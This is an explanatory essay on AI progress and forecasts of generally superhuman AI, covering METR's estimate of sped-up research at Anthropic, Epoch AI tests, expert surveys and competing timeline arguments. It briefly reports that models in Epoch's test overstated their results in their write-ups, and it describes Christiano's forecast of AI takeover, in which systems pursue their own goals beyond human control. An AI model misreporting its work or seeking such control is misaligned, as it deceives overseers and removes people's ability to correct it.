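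Anthropic's own statements also need careful reading. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

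METR's fuller investigation is the best outside evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They compared progress on the company's own version of the ECI before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

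Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

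Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. The estimate also depends on the spacing of a capability scale and covers only well-specified tasks. It is still fairly strong evidence that progress at one company sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause.

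In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

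In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results.

These tests conflict less with the companies' figures than they seem to, because a company can speed up its research a good deal by having agents write code and run experiments while people choose the ideas and interpret the results. The number and judgement of those people still limit the pace, as in the chess teams in which a person directed an engine. The strongest forms of recursive improvement require AI to choose the ideas and interpret the results too. Based on these tests, the models of mid-2026 could not yet do that reliably, but neither test included Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

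### How far a trend reaches

Extrapolation has worked well over periods of about a year. Extending the ECI line from June would have given a forecast about six points too low for November, and Cotra's forecast was also too low. A claim that progress is about to stop therefore needs a specific reason, such as a limit on power or data, and some evidence that the limit is close.

Over longer periods, the data are consistent with both steady exponential growth and an S-shaped curve that will level off. When an S-shaped curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential it resembles. Halfway to the ceiling, it is half the exponential's value, and that factor of two is about the uncertainty in a single METR estimate. METR sees no sign of a slowdown so far, and notes that when an S-shaped curve is fitted to such data, tiny changes can produce very different ceilings.

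Uncertainty in the growth rate also affects how soon models might complete longer tasks. METR's fit to models since 2023, made before the November update, gave a doubling time of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires between five and six doublings, which would take about 19 to 29 months across that range. Even then, the model would succeed at only half of such tasks, and only at software tasks that a program can score.

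General capability depends on the abilities that improve slowest as well as the average. A model could be 28 points above the human level at one ability and gaining 14 points a year, but 10 points below it at another and gaining only 2. Its average would already be 9 points above the human level, but it would take five years to reach that level at a job that needs both abilities, or two and a half if AI research doubled both rates. The top two models on the ECI are in a similar position, since Hong found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

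Researchers can also track trends only in abilities they can measure repeatedly. Benchmarks cover coding, mathematics and factual knowledge much better than they cover a historian's judgement or the management of a hospital. If progress in the measured fields carries over to the rest, rising benchmark scores are good evidence that present methods lead towards general superhuman capability. If it doesn't, models could exceed every expert on every existing benchmark and still be unable to do much of those experts' work.

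## What experts and forecasters expect, and why they disagree

Nobody can derive a date for generally superhuman AI from benchmark trends, so researchers also ask people for estimates. The answers range from a few years to never.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. Most of the people it counts as experts are not AI researchers. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

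The panel gave its latest published dates between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

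1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

This threshold is much higher than the median human level that Genewein and colleagues use for AGI, but much lower than their threshold for ASI.

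The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this verdict before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to leave out the assumption, but it changes the estimate. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

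The definition also makes the expected date later. A model that a company uses only internally doesn't count, and a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the milestone by years. The panel's other answers suggest that many members expect huge changes before then. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either they think AI could transform the world without meeting the definition, or they didn't check their answers for consistency.

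A median forecast also hides how uncertain the experts are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts came to agree. Genewein and colleagues warn that, with growth this fast, a median prediction may give decision-makers little information.

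### What a change of wording can do

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Earlier AI Impacts surveys also found much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

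Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts shows that many respondents weren't reporting a settled belief about dates. Perhaps "every occupation" made them think of surgeons and judges, while "every task" made them think of things computers already do.

The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with wording too. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, without a "none of these" option, and panelists predicted how the panel would eventually judge progress rather than what would happen. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would put 20% on "rapid". After criticism, the institute reworded its results, including those in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.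 Its 2026 question about AGI also depends on the panel's future verdict, although the wording makes this explicit.

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey gave no dates for AGI, but it is a good record of how sceptical the field was then. Since then, developers have not only scaled up their systems but also added far more reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tool use. The resulting systems have proved famous conjectures but still fail at Epoch AI's ordinary office tasks. This progress doesn't show which side was right, because the majority can credit it to new methods, while those who disagreed can reply that these methods were already part of the current approach in 2025.

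### Inside and outside an AI company

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
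| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work. The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

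The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and about how a given amount of automation would affect unemployment. The researchers therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the labour market.

That is plausible, since Anthropic's staff use the newest models all day and mostly write software, which the models do best. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job there, and staff gain if the company succeeds. The survey can't separate what the staff have learned from what they believed when they arrived.

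Both 2026 surveys also predate the autumn's results. A respondent who thought in August that a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was unlikely might answer differently after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or might object that an exceptional mathematician guided the proof.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts on AI gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Even excellent forecasters should expect a few such surprises in a tournament with 172 questions, but later errors in forecasting AI have also mostly been underestimates of its progress.

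In the late summer of 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year after the survey closed. That is consistent with the experts' forecast, but very few of them can have expected it so soon.

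The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon became outdated even faster. In the spring of 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Recent models succeed half the time on tasks that take people about a working week. On METR's type of curve, that corresponds to about ten hours at 80% success if *b* is 1, or five and a half if *b* is 0.7, so models may already have reached eight hours.

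Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that did better, with mostly accurate median forecasts for tests related to AI research. Half of these forecasters expected machines to match people at every task by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Their accuracy is some evidence for listening to people who expect this early, but predicting next year's test scores is a different skill from predicting when AI will be able to do everything. Extending a trend line would also have predicted the scores nearly as well.

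Some predictions have also overestimated AI progress. Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists. Nine years later, Marcus knew of none that it had replaced. Elon Musk had promised more than a million robotaxis within little more than a year. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Musk's late-2024 prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction still has a year left to come true.

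The forecasts that underestimated progress were about mathematics and software, where a program or a fixed mark scheme can grade the work, while those that overestimated it were about whole jobs in hospitals and on roads. A forecaster's accuracy on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on the other, and general capability requires both.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of experts and finds that all of them had moved their dates earlier in recent years. It considers none of the groups especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters are not taking full account of the evidence, because if they were, they should be as likely to move their dates later as earlier. But it would be rash to correct for this by making every date earlier still, because a group that expected AI to pass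 tests later than it did may still be right about when it will do people's jobs.

### The case for a few years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later, in Toronto, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge on Earth as people are now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

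Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover is a forecast of danger, but it implies at least a 10% chance that systems capable of a takeover will exist. His main reason for expecting such systems is that AI will speed up its own development, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He also calls the events of the last three to six months "extremely alarming", as quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. His forecast is hard to dismiss as advertising, since he says that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to make the risk acceptable. Hinton, who spoke at the same event, thinks superintelligence is closer than people had expected, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

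The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop. The group thinks the resulting models would make today's lists of what AI can't do irrelevant. Its forecasts include a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

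Amodei has been more cautious about dates since the Davos remark. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, in February 2026 he was 90% confident that within ten years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that does research at the level of Nobel laureates across many fields.

### The doubters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that the change will take decades. After a capability is invented, companies have to build products around it, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

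That argument concerns AI's effects, and a machine could be superhuman for years before hospitals changed how they used it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction about capability. They expected that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments of 2026 in which AI systems beat champion debaters count somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, but they don't refute it, because changing someone's opinion on a political issue is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

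Marcus and LeCun doubt the method. Marcus most recently objected to the amount of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof, and LeCun has long objected to learning from text instead of by acting. The computer scientist Cal Newport says flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. All three positions are compatible with someone else building it by another method.

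In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. The question was reasonable, since developers had already been using AI to write most of their code for some time. Two months later, METR published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. A doubling is a real acceleration, but it would count as an intelligence explosion only if it led to another doubling.

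### Right direction, uncertain speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts that AI is heading towards automated AI research, then systems more capable than any person, then a transformed world, but he doubts that all this will happen within years. Both camps tend to treat these two claims as one.

He starts from the view that a prediction of the largest and fastest change in human history needs unusually good evidence, because such predictions rarely come true. He expects slower self-improvement, weaker and more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society. But he thinks that no sceptical argument is decisive, and that governments should therefore prepare in case the sceptics are wrong. He also credits the other camp with the better forecasting record, citing the Olympiad and a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about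 the years to 2026.

The Olympiad is the better of the two examples because the institute fixed the question in advance and recorded everyone's answer. People remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it held up, and they may have forgotten dozens of others that were wrong.

Genewein and colleagues can't rule out that progress will keep accelerating, but they think it may equally reach the limits of present methods by the end of the decade.

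### What would change their minds

Most of the disagreement is about whether skill at tasks a program can check spreads to tasks it can't. Marcus would have good reason to reconsider if one system, without an expert steering it, did months of work that no program can grade in several fields, and experienced clients preferred the results to a specialist's. If scores in mathematics and coding kept climbing for two more years while results on jobs like Epoch's hardly moved, the people who expect general superintelligence soon should predict later dates.

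The AI Futures Project's answer to that second test is that AI only has to become good at AI research, and the resulting systems will work out the rest. Its forecasters ought to worry about a narrower failure, in which agents run thousands of experiments but still can't tell which are worth running. Conversely, if the speed-up at Anthropic doubled again and other companies saw the same, that would answer Naam's question.

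People who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about what would follow from them. So METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would predict after various hypothetical test results.

Opinions about whether models can learn on the job depend more on profession than on temperament. An engineer may see this ability as one more feature to add, while LeCun sees its absence as a sign that the design is wrong. If a model deployed at a company made a new employee's mistakes in its first week but had stopped making them by its tenth, without its developer retraining it, that would be strong evidence for the engineer's view. Several more years of models that start each project with nothing learned from the last would favour LeCun's, especially if developers had been trying hard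 to fix the problem.

Physical experiments matter most to people who forecast AI's effects. Amodei has written of AI compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and cpwalker replies that discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence. If AI-designed drugs began to reach patients in a third of the usual time, that would support Amodei's view. But slow experiments are a weak reason to deny that a system is superhuman, because human scientists wait for the same results. A system that chose better experiments than any human biologist would be better at biology, even if each experiment still took a year.

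Some of the apparent disagreement is about what counts as general. A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would seem to need great skill at a few things, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and improving AI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that beats strong professionals at every office job, at a reasonable price. A system could be capable of such a takeover and still be worse than a strong professional at child psychology, so someone could share Christiano's fears about the next three years and still think the panel's date is about right.
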